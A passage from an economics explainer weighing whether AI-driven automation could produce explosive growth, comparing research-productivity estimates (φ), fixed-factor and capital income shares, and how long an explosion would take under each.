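| 40% | 0.40 | -1.5 | None |

(The estimate by Erdil and colleagues meets the condition at 20% despite a φ of -4.4, because it comes with a λ of 1.33.)

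A φ of -2.1 and a φ of -4.4 lead to the same conclusion about explosive growth if scarce inputs such as land, minerals and energy receive 10% of income, but to opposite conclusions if they receive 30%. Past income shares are an uncertain guide to this number, because it would rise if machines became abundant while these inputs stayed scarce and were hard to replace.

Some economists consider an explosion much less likely. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, examine how AI changes the idea production function. Their simulations with American data produce explosive growth only under very unlikely combinations of parameters, according to *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*. Sequeira also co-wrote the meta-analyses, so an economist can evidently find a φ close to 1 for patents without expecting an explosion.

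American TFP data can be consistent with either fading or explosive growth, depending on how much of production machines take over. With a φ of -2.1 and fully automated research, growth fades if machines and other capital account for a third of production. It explodes if they account for 90%, because capital's share plus 1/(1 − φ) is then 1.22, above the threshold of 1.

The value of φ affects when growth explodes, even where it does not affect whether it does. Suppose the economy with a 10% fixed factor invests a constant share of output, and its stock of machines initially grows by 10% a year, with technology growing in step. The explosion then comes after about 60 years with the values of Bloom and colleagues and after about 80 with those of Erdil and colleagues. If the stock of machines initially grew by 30% a year, the waits would be about 20 and 27 years.
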